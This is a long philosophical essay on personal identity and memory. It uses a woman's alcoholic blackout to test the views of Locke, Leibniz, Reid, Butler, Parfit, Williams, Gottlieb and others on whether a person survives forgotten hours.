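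Locke was right that a drunkard's loss of memory is hard to prove, and it still is, but his argument for punishing the drunkard depends on that difficulty. Suppose that Ryback's patient had gone on to hit the other man with the chair. The doctors would have supplied the alcohol and could have tested his memory every half hour. He might have been faking, but the evidence of a real blackout would have been far better than any available to a court in the 1690s. On Locke's principles, the better that evidence was, the weaker the case for punishing him would be. Many people would agree with Molyneux that he ought to answer for the blow anyway.

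### Leibniz on the man who forgot everything

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz considers a more extreme case in *New Essays Concerning Human Understanding*. He repeats a story that the historian Sleidan, before he died, forgot everything he knew. Suppose that such a man became young again and relearned it all. Leibniz thinks this plainly would not make him a different man, and concludes that memory is not what makes someone the same man.

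This is a weak argument against Locke, who would agree that Sleidan is the same *man* because his life continues. The question was whether he is the same person. In *Leibniz, Locke and I*, Beck (1999) objects that Leibniz simply assumes that Sleidan survives. Beck thinks that when we feel someone has come through amnesia as the same person, it is because other things have lasted, such as their beliefs, projects or sense of humour. This explains why we find it so easy to judge the case of Ann, who has lost her memory of three hours and kept everything else. It also means that our confidence about Ann is no reason for confidence about Sleidan.

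Leibniz had a theory behind the example. Each soul keeps all its earlier impressions, every thought has at least some confused effect on later ones, and people could recall what they have forgotten if something reminded them in the right way. If so, Locke's irretrievable loss never happens. The research on complete blackouts makes this hard to believe, at least of the brain. Leibniz could still say that the soul keeps what the brain does not, but then nothing that drinkers do or fail to remember could count for or against him. (He had another argument, about two indistinguishable Earths, but that one concerns likeness and not forgetting.)

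### Reid's officer

Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, argued that Locke's account contradicts itself. Patarroyo notes that the objection was originally George Berkeley's, though it goes by Reid's name. In Reid's example, a boy is flogged for robbing an orchard, grows up to be a brave officer who captures an enemy standard, and becomes a general in old age. The officer remembers the flogging. The general remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the flogging.

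On Locke's account, the officer is the boy because he remembers what happened to the boy, and the general is the officer for the same reason. Identity is transitive, so if the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, then the general is the boy. But the general doesn't remember the flogging, so on Locke's account he is *not* the boy. Remembering can't be the same relation as identity, because it isn't transitive.

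Ann's case leads to the same contradiction in a single night. At 1 am she remembers lending the money in the spring, so on the memory account the woman at the party is the lender. At 9 am she still remembers lending it, so the woman in bed is also the lender, and the two must be the same person. But the woman in bed remembers nothing of the party after 11 pm, so on the same account they are different people.

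Weinberg (2011), in *Locke on Personal Identity*, reports the usual repair, which dates from the early 1950s. The general need not remember the boy, provided he remembers someone who did. A chain of memories is enough, with the officer as the middle link. This works for the general but not obviously for Ann, because at 9 she remembers nobody who remembered 1 am. Her case is a difficulty for any theory that relies on overlapping chains of memory.

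The editor of a modernised edition of Reid's essay on memory, which includes *Locke on duration*, offers a second way out. He objects that Reid is being uncharitable, and suggests that Locke may have meant only that consciousness of a past act is *enough* to make someone the person who did it, taking for granted whatever else follows by ordinary logic. The general is then the same person as the boy, by transitivity, and the contradiction disappears.

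This does help Ann. She is the lender at 1 am and the lender at 9, so she is one person throughout. But it removes the basis for Locke's verdict on the drunkard. Nearly every drunkard remembers something of his sober life, as Goodwin's men did, so nearly every drunkard would be the same person as the sober man, and God would have no reason to let him off. It also conflicts with Locke's claim that whatever a person cannot recollect and make his own by consciousness belongs to him no more than if some other being had done it. That claim makes consciousness necessary as well as sufficient. The editor's theory is consistent, and probably better, but it is hard to find in the chapter.

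Reid also complained that consciousness stops in sound sleep. Locke holds that one thing can't begin to exist twice, so it seems that a person must end every night and a new one begin every morning. Catharine Trotter Cockburn had already answered a similar charge against Locke in 1702. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Locke, critics said his view implied that we wake with new souls each day, and she replied that a moving body that comes to rest doesn't become a new body when it moves again. That seems a fair answer for Ann asleep at 4 am, but it doesn't help with Ann at 1 am, because she was conscious then and no memory connects that consciousness to her consciousness now.

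### Butler's circle and quasi-memory

Joseph Butler, an English bishop and philosopher, made the other famous objection in 1736. He wrote that "consciousness of personal identity presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute, personal identity".

The trouble is easiest to see with a false memory. Suppose Ann seems to remember arriving at the party. She might really remember it, or she might have imagined it after hearing her friends talk. The natural way to distinguish the two is to say that in a real memory, the person who arrived was Ann. But the theory was supposed to explain what makes that person Ann. It is circular to explain this by the fact that she remembers arriving, and then to explain remembering by the fact that the person who arrived was Ann. Reid made the related complaint that memory is like a witness, whose testimony can't bring about the event he describes.

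Locke partly sees the problem. He admits that a mind might seem to remember doing something that it never did, and that perhaps somebody else did. His answer is that a good God would not let a person suffer for another's deeds through such a mistake. In giving this answer, Locke concedes that there is a fact about whose deed it was, and that an apparent memory can be wrong about it.

The modern answer is to define a kind of memory without mentioning identity. Sydney Shoemaker introduced this "quasi-memory" in 1970, and Parfit took it up in *Reasons and Persons*. I quasi-remember an experience if I seem to remember having it, if someone did have it, and if my seeming to remember depends on that experience in the right kind of way. That person need not be me. An ordinary memory is then a quasi-memory of one's own experience, and a theory of identity can use quasi-memories without assuming what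 it sets out to explain.

Suppose Ann's friends describe the quarrel and she later pictures it so vividly that she takes the picture for a memory. Her apparent memory depends on the quarrel, but not in "the right kind of way", because it comes from what other people told her. One can exclude such cases by requiring that the experience left a trace in a brain and that this trace now produces the apparent memory. Requiring that the trace stayed in the *same person's* brain would be circular, because the account is meant to explain what makes someone the same person.

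If surgeons copied such a trace from the brain of Tom, who watched the quarrel from the stairs, into Ann's, she would seem to remember looking down at a shouting woman. She would be quasi-remembering what Tom saw, but nobody would conclude that she was Tom. So one quasi-memory can't be enough for identity, and the theory has to require many of them, or other psychological links as well. Some philosophers also doubt that one could have a memory from the inside while leaving open whose experience it was. Still, I think quasi-memory answers the charge of circularity as Butler made it.

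Quasi-memory does not help with Ann's blank, though, because she has no quasi-memory of the quarrel either. Butler made the separate point that we need not be conscious of a past action to have done it. Reid agreed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity* summarizes his view as holding that memory is neither necessary nor sufficient for personal identity. Quasi-memory repairs the claim that memory is sufficient, but the drunkard is a problem for the claim that it is necessary.

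### Remembering an act and owning it

All these objections assume that Locke meant memory by "consciousness". Reid read him that way, and Locke does call consciousness of the past a present representation of a past action. On this reading, the woman who wakes after a complete blackout is not the person who shouted. But on the simple memory account, no single drunken Ann lasts from 11 until 2 either. By 1 am Ann had already forgotten what she said at midnight, so the account breaks the night into short, overlapping stretches.

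If the blackout was fragmentary, Locke's answer depends on what he means by "can". He speaks of how far consciousness *can* be extended, and he allows that people recover memories they had lost for twenty years. So if Tom's mention of the stairs brings the quarrel back to Ann, it was hers all along. If the trace is there but nothing ever revives it, the account has no clear answer, because Locke does not explain what sort of possibility he has in mind.

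Other scholars, including Kenneth Winkler, think Locke meant something closer to ownership. On this reading, a person extends back to the acts she takes to be her own, and Locke does write of a self that "owns and imputes to itself past actions". Ann may seem to own her act in this sense, because when she hears what she did, she recognises her own grievance in it, winces and rings her friend to apologise.

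Ann does not own the quarrel in Winkler's sense when she accepts it on her friends' word, as she might accept that she bit a cousin at the age of two. Winkler denies that people choose which acts to own, since otherwise a criminal could escape by disowning his crime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Locke quotes him: "I accept what my consciousness reveals to me." Ann's consciousness reveals nothing about the quarrel, so after a complete blackout this reading gives the same answer as the memory reading.

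If we loosen the standard so that Ann's apology counts, it also counts things she never did. If Tom falsely tells her, as a joke, that she also smashed a vase, and she believes him and is just as ashamed, then by the looser standard she is the person who smashed it. To rule this out, the theory needs some fact about who smashed the vase that doesn't depend on what Ann accepts, so it faces Butler's objection again.

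Weinberg argues that Locke himself needed such a fact. Everyone forgets things, so God may have to restore some of people's memories to judge them fairly. He would then have to know which memories to restore to whom, and he couldn't learn that from what each person now remembers or accepts as their own. Locke says in one passage that the self continues through time by "the same continued consciousness", and Weinberg takes this to be an objective fact, much like the continuing life of an oak. On that reading, one consciousness could run through Ann's evening and her morning despite the gap in her memory, and the quarrel would be hers.

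That result is attractive, but it is hard to reconcile with Locke's view of the drunkard, because it would make the drunkard guilty before God as well as before the court. It also does not explain what a continued consciousness consists in, if not a soul, a living brain or a set of memories.

The simple memory account is at least clear, and it implies that someone who forgets an hour is not the person who lived it. Locke accepted this, but his evidence was a legal practice and a figure of speech, and both have simpler explanations. In Ann's case the account leads to a contradiction, because the drinker and the woman with the headache both remember lending the money, which makes each of them the same person as the lender but not the same person as each other.

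## Whether you survive an hour you will forget

Some sleeping pills stop a person from storing memories before they send him to sleep. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes taking one. He stays awake for an hour, and the next morning he remembers nothing of the second half. Suppose that during that half-hour he sees the answer to a practical problem that has been worrying him. Normally it would be enough to decide what to do, because he would wake up with the decision. Now he has to write himself a letter and leave it where he will find it, as if he were writing to somebody else. Parfit adds that he once found such a letter under his razor and had no memory of writing it. (He calls the effect retrograde amnesia. Since the forgotten half-hour comes after the pill, it is anterograde in the sense used above, like a blackout.)

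Parfit says that during this half-hour he is on a "psychological branch-line". He still remembers his past, but in the morning he will not remember anything he thinks now. He says the man who wakes up will not be psychologically continuous with him "as I am now", but will be continuous with him "as I was half an hour ago". A web page of quotations headed *amnesia* omits the words between those two phrases, so there Parfit seems to deny the continuity with his earlier self that he meant to assert. *Personal identity and division*, a lecture handout by Speaks (2018), quotes the passage correctly.

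Ann's night has the same form. Her branch-line would run from 11 pm until she falls asleep. Whether it is a branch depends on what counts as a link between the woman at 1 am and the woman at 9 am. Parfit's definitions and his remarks about the pill imply different answers.

### Counting the links

In Parfit's account, a person is directly connected to an earlier time by each experience she remembers from it, each intention she formed then and later carries out, and each belief, desire or trait she has kept. There may be one connection between two times or many thousands. Parfit calls connectedness strong when the number of connections over a day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness.

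Nobody knows how to count the connections in a mind, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose that a person normally keeps 1,000 connections from one day to the next, of which 200 are memories of what she lived through, 100 are intentions, and 700 are beliefs, desires and traits. The count includes only connections that differ from person to person, because Parfit gives less weight to shared ones, such as remembering how to speak English.

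| From | To | Memories of living through the earlier time | Intentions kept | Beliefs, desires and traits kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day | The next day | 200 | 100 | 700 | 1,000 |
| The hours before 11 pm | 1 am | 170 | 90 | 680 | 940 |
| The hours before 11 pm | 9 am | 160 | 85 | 690 | 935 |
| 1 am | 9 am | 0 | 80 | 680 | 760 |

If we first count only memories, half the normal number is 100. The drinker at 1 am is strongly connected to the woman who arrived at the party, and so is the woman who wakes at 9. But the drinker and the waker share no direct memory link and, as with the repair of Locke's theory, no chain of links connects them. On this count the waker is not psychologically continuous with the drinker, as Parfit's remarks about the pill imply.

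If we count everything, the last row's total of 760 is above the threshold of 500. Ann has lost whatever she decided after 11, but she has the same job, temper and grievance about the loan as she had at 1 am. On this count, the drinker and the waker are strongly connected directly, without needing a chain.

This result does not depend much on the figures. If memories of the earlier hours make up a share *m* of the normal total and everything else survives the night, the remaining connectedness is 1 − *m*. Ann's connectedness to her evening therefore falls below half only if those memories have more than half the weight. The simple memory account gives them all the weight. Parfit suggests that the other links may be enough to preserve identity even after complete amnesia, and says that he would rather lose his memory than have surgery that gave him a quite different and obnoxious character.

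That makes his description of the pill too strong. A man who has spent half an hour thinking about a practical problem has almost all the same convictions, attachments and habits as the man who wakes up. By Parfit's test they are strongly connected and therefore continuous. He loses only what began in that half-hour, such as the solution and the decision. The letter depends on the connections that remain, because the man who finds it must want what the writer wanted and trust his judgment.

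### Is the evening a fork?

If survival depends only on memory, Ann's life seems to split into two branches at 11 pm. One ends when she falls asleep, and the other starts when she wakes up.

Psychological theories usually include a rule against branching. Suppose that surgeons put each half of Ann's brain into a different body and that both patients wake up remembering her life. They are two people, so they can't both be Ann. Under the rule in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Remembering who you are* (2005), an earlier person and a later person are the same only if they are psychologically continuous and there is no branching. Branching occurs when two people at some later time are both continuous with the earlier person, or two people at some earlier time are both continuous with the later one.

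It is unclear how this rule applies to Ann. If the drinker and the waker are two people, and branches count even when they exist at different times, then neither is the woman who came to the party, and Ann stopped existing at 11, when she began to forget. By the same reasoning, a patient who takes midazolam before a minor operation does not survive it. If the drinker and the waker are one person, there is no branching and Ann survives. But we can't apply the rule until we know whether there is one person or two, which the theory was supposed to determine.

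Pruss (2015), in *Personal identity memory and fission*, compares two cases. In one, Sam permanently loses his memories of the previous two hours at 4 pm. In the other, someone copies Sam's memories into a spare brain at 2 pm, and the spare brain travels forward in time to 4 pm, when someone kills Sam. In both cases, the person at 3 pm and the person at 5 pm remember Sam's morning, but the person at 5 remembers nothing of what the person at 3 did. If identity consists only of memory links, the two cases need the same verdict, so either Sam survives by being copied or two hours of amnesia destroy him. To say that Sam survives the amnesia but not the copying, one has to appeal to something besides memory, such as the one brain that lasts all afternoon in the amnesia case.

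The MIT slides also suggest joining the two prongs by letting a chain run both from a person to someone she remembers and from a person to someone who remembers her. Reid's officer and general might both remember the boy, which would link them even if the general remembers nothing of the officer. The woman at 9 and the drinker both remember lending the money, so memories alone make Ann one person, as they did on the reading of Locke that Reid's editor suggested. But a two-way chain also joins the two patients who each have half of her brain, so the theory still needs a rule against branching. A rule that forbade only branches existing at the same time would separate the patients and keep Ann one person, but it would also allow Sam to survive as the copy.

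The American philosopher David Lewis described forks differently, in an account that Parfit discussed in 1976. On Lewis's view, two people can share their early stages and separate later, and we count them as one until they do. If only memories mattered, two women would have shared Ann's body at 10 pm, and one of them would have had only a few hours to live. This description is consistent, but there is little reason to adopt it for Ann, because once we count her beliefs and character as well as her memories, the evening no longer forks and she has only forgotten part of it.

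### Williams and the fear of torture

The English philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that psychological links, however many, could settle who someone is. *The Self and the Future* (Williams, 1970) begins with a case that seems to show the opposite. A machine swaps the information in the brains of two men, A and B. Beforehand, the experimenter tells them that one of the resulting people will get $100,000 and the other will be tortured, and asks each to choose selfishly who gets what. A asks for the money to go to the person with B's body. If the experimenter has that person tortured instead, he will complain that this is not what he chose, because he remembers making A's choice. It is natural to conclude that he is A, and that A was wise to care about where his memories would go, not about his body.

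Williams then tells a second story, which seems different from the first. Someone who has you in his power says that he will torture you tomorrow, and you are frightened. He adds that he will first make you forget this announcement, which doesn't help, since you can still be tortured after forgetting the warning. He says that you will have forgotten everything else too. You are still afraid, because you can imagine waking up in agony after an accident with no idea who you are. He tells you that your character will change and that you will seem to remember a different life. Now you are afraid of madness as well as torture. Finally, he says that the new memories will match the life of another living man, because he will copy them from that man's brain. It is hard to see why this should comfort you. Yet this is the machine case again, told from A's point of view and without B's side of the exchange.

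Ann might face a mild version of this. Suppose she falls on the stairs at 1 am, and a friend who is a nurse warns her that her ankle will hurt badly in the morning. Even if the nurse adds that Ann will have forgotten the fall and the warning by then, Ann won't conclude that someone else will feel the pain.

Williams suggests that behind such fears lies the principle that no psychological state you may be in tomorrow rules out your being in pain, except one that rules out pain itself, such as unconsciousness. Physical pain hardly depends on character or belief, but some other fears depend on them much more. If you are terrified of heights and learn that tomorrow you will be on a mountaintop but cured of your phobia, you no longer have the same reason to be afraid.

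Anyone who thinks that A leaves his body has to say when. Williams describes six cases, each followed by torture:

1. An operation gives A total amnesia.
2. It also changes his character.
3. It also gives him invented memories.
4. His new memories and character match those of a real man, B.
5. The experimenter copies them from B's brain and leaves B as he was.
6. The experimenter does the same but also puts A's memories and character into B.

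A clearly has reason to fear the pain in the first case. Each later case adds a detail that seems to make no difference to him, and the sixth differs from the fifth only in what happens to B. If the man with A's body isn't A in the sixth case, he isn't A in the fifth either, since he is the same in both. But nobody else in the fifth case has a better claim to be A, so A must have stopped existing at some earlier step, and no step seems to be the one where that happens.

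Williams says that A can do nothing with the answer that some of the cases are borderline. If A knew that one of five people would be hurt, he could hope and fear, because the victim would turn out either to be him or not. If it is undecidable in principle whether the victim is A, it will never turn out either way, and there is no half-and-half pain for him to expect. Williams remains uncertain. He suggests that a selfish A should perhaps direct the torture to the person with B's body, but admits that this would be risky.

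A's fear may prove less than it seems to, because the torturer says "you" throughout, which assumes that the victim will be A. Williams noticed this assumption and did not think it was obviously a mistake. In *Williams on the Self and the Future*, Ninan (2021) tells a third story about the same machine. The torturer says that tomorrow you will wake up in a strange body with your memories and character intact, and that he will torture you then. You are just as afraid. The physical and psychological links are the same as in Williams's second story, but you now imagine leaving your body rather than staying in it.

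Ninan argues that the two stories together support the "simple view", which holds that facts about who is who do not follow from facts about bodily and psychological links. He does not claim that it is true, and he notes that other philosophers have concluded that our judgments about such cases are unreliable, or that there is no fact about which kind of link identity depends on.

If Ninan is right, we fear for whichever person the story calls "you". When Ann dreads the pain in her ankle, she assumes that she will feel it, so her dread is not independent evidence that she will. The assumption is still a good one, because the woman at 9 will have her body, her brain and nearly all of her beliefs.

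### Parfit's spectra

Parfit replied to Williams by breaking the operation into tiny steps. He first retold the case with a surgeon who gives him amnesia and then makes him believe he is Napoleon, all while he is in pain. A defender of psychological continuity might say that an overlapping chain of short-term memories runs through the ordeal. Such a chain also runs through Ann's blackout and ends when she falls asleep. Parfit therefore added a moment of unconsciousness that breaks the chain, but the fear remained.

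Next he supposed that the surgeon has many switches, each of which removes a few of Parfit's memories, adds a few of Napoleon's and changes his character slightly. Parfit plainly survives the first switch, and no later switch seems enough to kill him, so he seems to survive them all, even though by the end he has no psychological links to his old self. The argument resembles the old puzzle about a heap of sand: if taking away one grain always leaves a heap, then a single grain is a heap.

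A similar argument works against theories that rely on the body. Surgeons could replace 1% of his cells with exact duplicates, or 50%, or 99%. No percentage looks critical, and the person who wakes up always has his memories and character. This seems to show that physical links are unnecessary, as the first argument seemed to show for psychological links. One could accept both conclusions by saying that either kind of link is enough.

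Parfit's last series of cases, the Combined Spectrum, rules this out. Here the surgeons replace his cells with cells like those of the film star Greta Garbo at thirty. After a few replacements he is much the same but enjoys acting. At the far end is a copy of Garbo with no link to him, and he has clearly not survived. Either there is a sharp line, with one small group of cells and one small change of character making the difference between life and death, although nobody could ever discover where it was, or, in some middle cases, the question of whether he survives has no answer. Parfit finds the second possibility less implausible, and it supports his view that questions of identity need not have a yes-or-no answer. He calls the question empty in these middle cases.

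In a 1984 review of *Reasons and Persons*, Williams objected that Parfit looks at people only from the outside. If a future pain will be mine, I can imagine having it, and it seems that it can't be indeterminate whether I can properly imagine this. Williams allowed that Parfit might have strengthened his case by discussing the point, and Ninan's stories suggest how. If we can imagine ourselves undergoing almost anything, then when we picture a future pain we always picture a definite "me", whether or not the facts settle who will feel it.

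We can judge Ann's case without resolving this dispute. Her blackout did less damage than the surgeon's first few switches do, because she lost three hours of memory and gained no false memories. Sleidan, who was said to have forgotten everything he knew, is much further along the surgeon's series of switches, and Parfit's claim that some questions of identity are empty is more tempting in his case.

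### The same animal and the same stream

Animalists don't need to count psychological links, because Ann's organism stayed alive all night. *Persistence Without Personhood* (Gottlieb 2021) explains that animalists compare being a person with being a firefighter or a New Yorker, which an organism can become and later stop being.

Animalism answers the question of identity quickly but leaves practical questions open. Eric Olson, a leading animalist, accepts that concerns such as responsibility are closely connected with psychological continuity and need not follow identity. An animalist can therefore be sure that Ann shouted at her friend and still be unsure whether she ought to apologise.

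Barry Dainton and Tim Bayne hold that what matters for survival is phenomenal continuity, the flow of experience from one moment to the next. As Gottlieb describes it, their argument uses two imaginary devices. One moves a person's memories, beliefs and character into another brain, and the other redirects the stream of consciousness. If the first device swaps your psychology with Smith's while your stream continues unbroken in your own brain, Dainton and Bayne say that you stay with the stream, although you now have Smith's memories.

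On this view a blackout is an easy case. Ann's behaviour suggests that her experience continued from 11 until she fell asleep, and it doesn't matter what she remembers afterwards. Sleep is harder because, if the stream stops, the theory has to explain why the stream that begins in the morning is hers. Philosophers call this the bridge problem. The reports that Michalak and colleagues collected from woken sleepers suggest that the stream may stop less often than people suppose, but a general anaesthetic may still stop it altogether. One answer is that the capacity to have experiences that would join up in a single stream lasts even when the stream stops. Ann's brain presumably keeps that capacity overnight, so in her case this theory gives the same answer as the view that she is her brain.

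Without a bridge, the theory would turn us into what Thomas Nagel called day-persons. A day-person exists only as long as a stream of consciousness continues without interruption, so she dies when she falls asleep. Parfit points out that day-persons really exist, in the sense that something fits the description, and that there are as many of them at any moment as there are conscious people. He thinks the concept is worse than that of a person because it draws unimportant boundaries. One could likewise define an evening-person who lasts from 11 until Ann falls asleep. Something would fit that definition too, but most of what Ann cares about would outlast the evening-person.

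### A subject without a person

Gottlieb accepts for the sake of argument that we are subjects who persist through phenomenal continuity, but he denies that this is enough for us to persist as the same person. He uses "person" in roughly Locke's sense and stresses that a person has reason to care about her own future. He argues that a subject must be able to access its experiences to be a person, which means being able to use them in thinking, planning, remembering and reporting.

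Gottlieb borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Block. You are deep in conversation while a pneumatic drill is running outside, and at noon you notice the noise. You had been hearing it all along without accessing the experience. Gottlieb then imagines a man named John who dies and wakes up in an afterlife where all his experiences are like the sound of the drill before noon. John tastes a fine dinner, but he can't say that he is tasting it, doesn't want any more of it and won't remember it. Gottlieb says the being in the afterlife is John, but that John has no selfish reason during his life on Earth to care what happens to him there.

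Ann at 1 am is very different. She can't remember what she hears for long, but she can still report it, reason about it and act on it, so on Gottlieb's account she is still a person during the blackout.

Another of Gottlieb's cases bears on whether she is the same person in the morning. John murders Bill, whom he hates. A machine then wipes John's psychology while his stream of experience continues, leaving a cheerful man who believes in forgiveness and has no memory of Bill. Gottlieb says this man is the same subject as John but a different person, and not even a candidate for blame. He contrasts him with a John who was drugged against his will before the murder. That John may have an excellent excuse, but he is the right person to question, because psychological continuity does not require an unbroken chain of direct links.

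Gottlieb bases this on a distinction drawn by the philosopher Marya Schechtman. A mother who finds a broken lamp first has to work out which child knocked it over, and then whether that child was careless or had a seizure. For Gottlieb, someone who is not the same person is ruled out at the first step. Ann passes that step as easily as the drugged John does, and her choice to drink is relevant to the second.

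His theory has a less attractive consequence. Gottlieb says that nobody should blame the man who is left, even if John arranged for the machine to wipe his mind after the murder. Molyneux would have objected that John chose to be in that state. Gottlieb replies that such a choice is close to suicide, and perhaps worse, so few murderers would make it.

Williams and Gottlieb disagree about whether one should fear pain that a greatly altered self will feel. Williams thinks the pain is frightening whatever else has changed. Gottlieb thinks John has no reason to dread pain in the afterlife, partly because John wants nothing there, and on some theories a pain hurts only if one wants it to stop. Those theories are disputed, and Gottlieb admits that most people's first reaction would be to fear the pain. If a sensation can hurt without any desire to be rid of it, John does have something to fear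 from a future in which he is no longer a person. The disagreement doesn't arise in Ann's case, because the woman with the bad ankle will certainly want it to stop hurting.

### Identity or the links themselves

Parfit thought that identity is not what we should care about, even when there is a clear answer about it. His main argument uses the operation in which surgeons put the two halves of a brain into two bodies. If only one transplant worked, Ann would survive as that patient. If both work, she can't be both patients and there is no reason to pick one, so the best description is that she is neither. But her relation to each patient is the same as it would have been if the other transplant had failed. That relation would have been enough for her to survive, so a double success can't be as bad as death.

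Derek Parfit put this as a formula, PI = R + U. Personal identity (PI) is relation R, which is psychological connectedness, continuity or both, plus U, the condition that R holds between a person and only one future person. U depends on whether somebody else exists, which can hardly be what makes survival valuable, so most of the value must lie in R.

Speaks supposes that each transplant has a 0.6 chance of success. If the surgeons try only one, you have a 0.6 chance of surviving. If they try both, the chance that exactly one succeeds is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Someone who cares only about identity should therefore ask for one operation, because a double success would count as her death. But the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.84, and nearly anyone would ask for both.

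Relation R can hold to different degrees, which suggests that survival can be more or less complete. Parfit thought its value depended on which psychological links remained, not just how many. If hypnosis rid him of his untidiness, laziness, fear of flying, nicotine addiction and every memory of a wretched life, he would be less connected to his past but better off. He also argued that an unbroken chain of memories is not enough. If he knew that in two days he would remember only the day in between, the chain would be intact, but he would have lost something most people would deeply regret losing.

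Judged this way, Ann has lost little. Speaks makes the same point about the sleeping pill. It would be slightly better to remember the last half-hour, but nobody is terrified of forgetting it. The length of the gap matters too. The salesman who woke in Las Vegas had lost days, and could not have said what he had done or promised in them.

Parfit also used the pill to defend a claim about duplication. In his example, a machine copies a man who will die within days, and his exact duplicate lives on Mars. Parfit argued that this is nearly as good as ordinary survival, because the dying man, like the man who has taken the pill, is on a short branch-line. He admitted that this was among the hardest of his claims to believe. The man who takes the pill passes his beliefs, desires and character directly to the man who wakes up, but the dying man passes nothing to his duplicate, because both got their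 minds from the man who stepped into the machine. We may be calm about the pill because of those direct links, and if so, the dying man has little reason to share that calm.

In *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, Parfit (1999) no longer defends a purely psychological account of identity. He finds it acceptable to say that we are essentially human beings, who exist before they become persons and may go on existing after they stop being persons. "Person" would then be a word like "child", which applies to someone for only part of her life. He thought this change was less important than it looks, since he still believed that identity is not what matters. This puts him close to Olson, who separates our practical concerns from identity for his own reasons.

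Degrees suit some concerns better than others. If Ann knew at 1 am that she was in a blackout, she might want to know whether she would be the one who woke up with the painful ankle. Telling her that 760 of her 1,000 links would last until morning would not help. But suppose her friend has just offered to pay half the money on Friday, and she has agreed not to ask for the rest. She will wake up wanting the whole sum and knowing nothing of the agreement. If she wants to keep her word, she should write the agreement down, as Parfit did.

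## Two people in the same mental state

The stranger who is in exactly Ann's state of mind at 1 am has no link to Ann's past or future. She has her own body, she lent her money to somebody else, and she will wake up in her own bed. If she and Ann are still one subject at that moment, it can only be because their mental states are alike.

### Leibniz's two Earths

Leibniz raised nearly this case against Locke in the *New Essays*. He imagined a distant second Earth that nobody could tell from ours, where each of us has a counterpart with the same looks, thoughts and apparent memories. God could swap the members of every pair without anyone noticing. Locke held that consciousness alone determines personal identity, and nothing in their consciousness distinguishes the members of a pair. He therefore seems forced to say that each pair is one person in two places. Leibniz thought this obviously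 absurd. He concluded that something besides consciousness must make them two, and he took this to be the soul.

He didn't think the two Earths could stay alike for long, though. In his view, any two things differ somewhere, if only in their hidden constitution, and a hidden difference must eventually become noticeable. His pairs match only in what people can notice, and he gives no verdict on perfect matches because he thought they were impossible.

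Beck thinks a Lockean can answer Leibniz without appealing to souls. The Lockean might admit that psychological facts are sometimes not enough to settle identity, or say that two bodies make two psychologies, however similar. Quasi-memory suggests another answer. Ann's apparent memory of lending the money depends on a loan made on this Earth, and her counterpart's depends on a loan made on the other one, so neither woman quasi-remembers the other's life. But this assumes two experiences of lending money. If there was one experience, which happened in both places, then both women remember it.

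Leibniz was closer to Locke than the example suggests. In the same chapter he grants that if God gave each of two minds the other's consciousness and outward appearances, personal identity would go with the appearances, not the soul. Margaret Wilson found this inconsistent with Leibniz's belief that we are immaterial substances, and *Personal Identity in the Nouveaux Essais and the Order of Principles* defends him against this charge. Either way, the concession does not settle the case of the two Earths, because both members of a pair already have the same appearances.

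### Two men who remember the Gunpowder Plot

Williams argued, without appealing to souls, that being just like someone is not the same as being that person. In an essay reprinted in *Problems of the Self* (Williams, 1973), a quiet, churchgoing man called Charles wakes up one morning loud-mouthed and blasphemous. He claims to remember doing things that fit the life of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. Every claim that historians can check is correct, and some of the others explain facts that had puzzled them. Someone might conclude that Fawkes has come back in Charles's body.

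But if this could happen to Charles, it could happen at the same time to his brother Robert. They can't both be Fawkes, because Fawkes would be in two places at once and Charles would be the same man as Robert. There is also no reason to pick one of them. Williams thinks we should say that both men have mysteriously become like Fawkes. This is also the best description when Charles changes alone, because he is related to Fawkes in the same way whether or not Robert has changed too.

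Williams admits that this is not a proof, since someone could insist that the number of claimants makes a difference. To support it, he compares characters with houses. Living in the same house is different from living in exactly similar houses. But two men with the same character simply have exactly similar characters, and the same goes for what they claim to remember. Williams says that only the body lets us distinguish being the same from being exactly alike, so without it the idea of personal identity has no content.

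A believer in souls could reply that Fawkes's soal has entered Charles and not Robert. That would be a real difference between them, but nobody could detect it. For all anyone could tell, the soul might have gone to a third man who remembers nothing of Fawkes's life, just as the man Locke met who believed he had the soul of Socrates remembered nothing of Socrates's life.

Another reply again uses the rule against branching: Charles is Fawkes as long as nobody else has an equal claim. In a later essay, Williams shows how odd this rule is when likeness is the only link. If Charles and Robert both wake up with minds like Fawkes's, then neither is Fawkes, but we could turn Charles into Fawkes by getting rid of Robert. One objection is that bodies might also divide, as an amoeba does. Williams replies that a body produced by division has a different history from one that has simply carried on,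 whereas Robert's existence makes no difference to Charles himself.

In the same essay he imagines a machine that stores all the information in a woman's brain and prints it into several new people. He thinks they would all be the same person in the sense that two copies of a newspaper are the same paper. Philosophers call the newspaper a type and its copies tokens. Pomona College's *Reading Williams* (1999), a set of course notes, illustrates the difference with a man in a supermarket queue limited to nine items. He has ten cans each of beans, tomatoes, soup and juice, but insists that he has only four items because he is counting types, while the people behind him count forty tokens.

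Williams says that someone who loved Mary Smith only as a type would be like an opera lover who goes to a bad local production of *Figaro* because it is better than no *Figaro*. They would accept the nearest Mary Smith even if she was in poor shape, because she would still be a Mary Smith. He thinks that much of what we call loving a person would break down under such an arrangement. Ann and the stranger are the same type of mind at 1 am, but that doesn't make them one subject unless a subject is itself a type.

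### Why a close match is not enough

In practice the stranger would at best be very similar to Ann, and similarity isn't enough to make two minds identical. Suppose we describe a mind at a given moment by its answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is angry, whether it is thinking about money and whether the room seems to spin, and count two minds as the same if they differ on five answers or fewer. Ann then counts as the same as someone who differs from her on five answers, who counts as the same as someone who differs on five more. After twenty such steps we reach a person who differs from Ann on every question. Identity is transitive, so if each neighbouring pair is one person, Ann is that person too.

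A stricter limit only makes the chain longer. If we allow a difference of *d* at each step, *n* steps can cover a difference of *n* × *d*. Any limit above zero therefore lets a long enough chain reach any mind, which would make everyone the same person.

Strong connectedness fails in the same way, as Parfit points out in *What We Believe Ourselves To Be*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, so he relied on overlapping chains of it. Chains work reasonably well for memories and intentions, because each link runs from a mind to a later mind that it helped to produce. But likeness can hold between any two people, so counting whole chains of likeness would bring back the absurd result.

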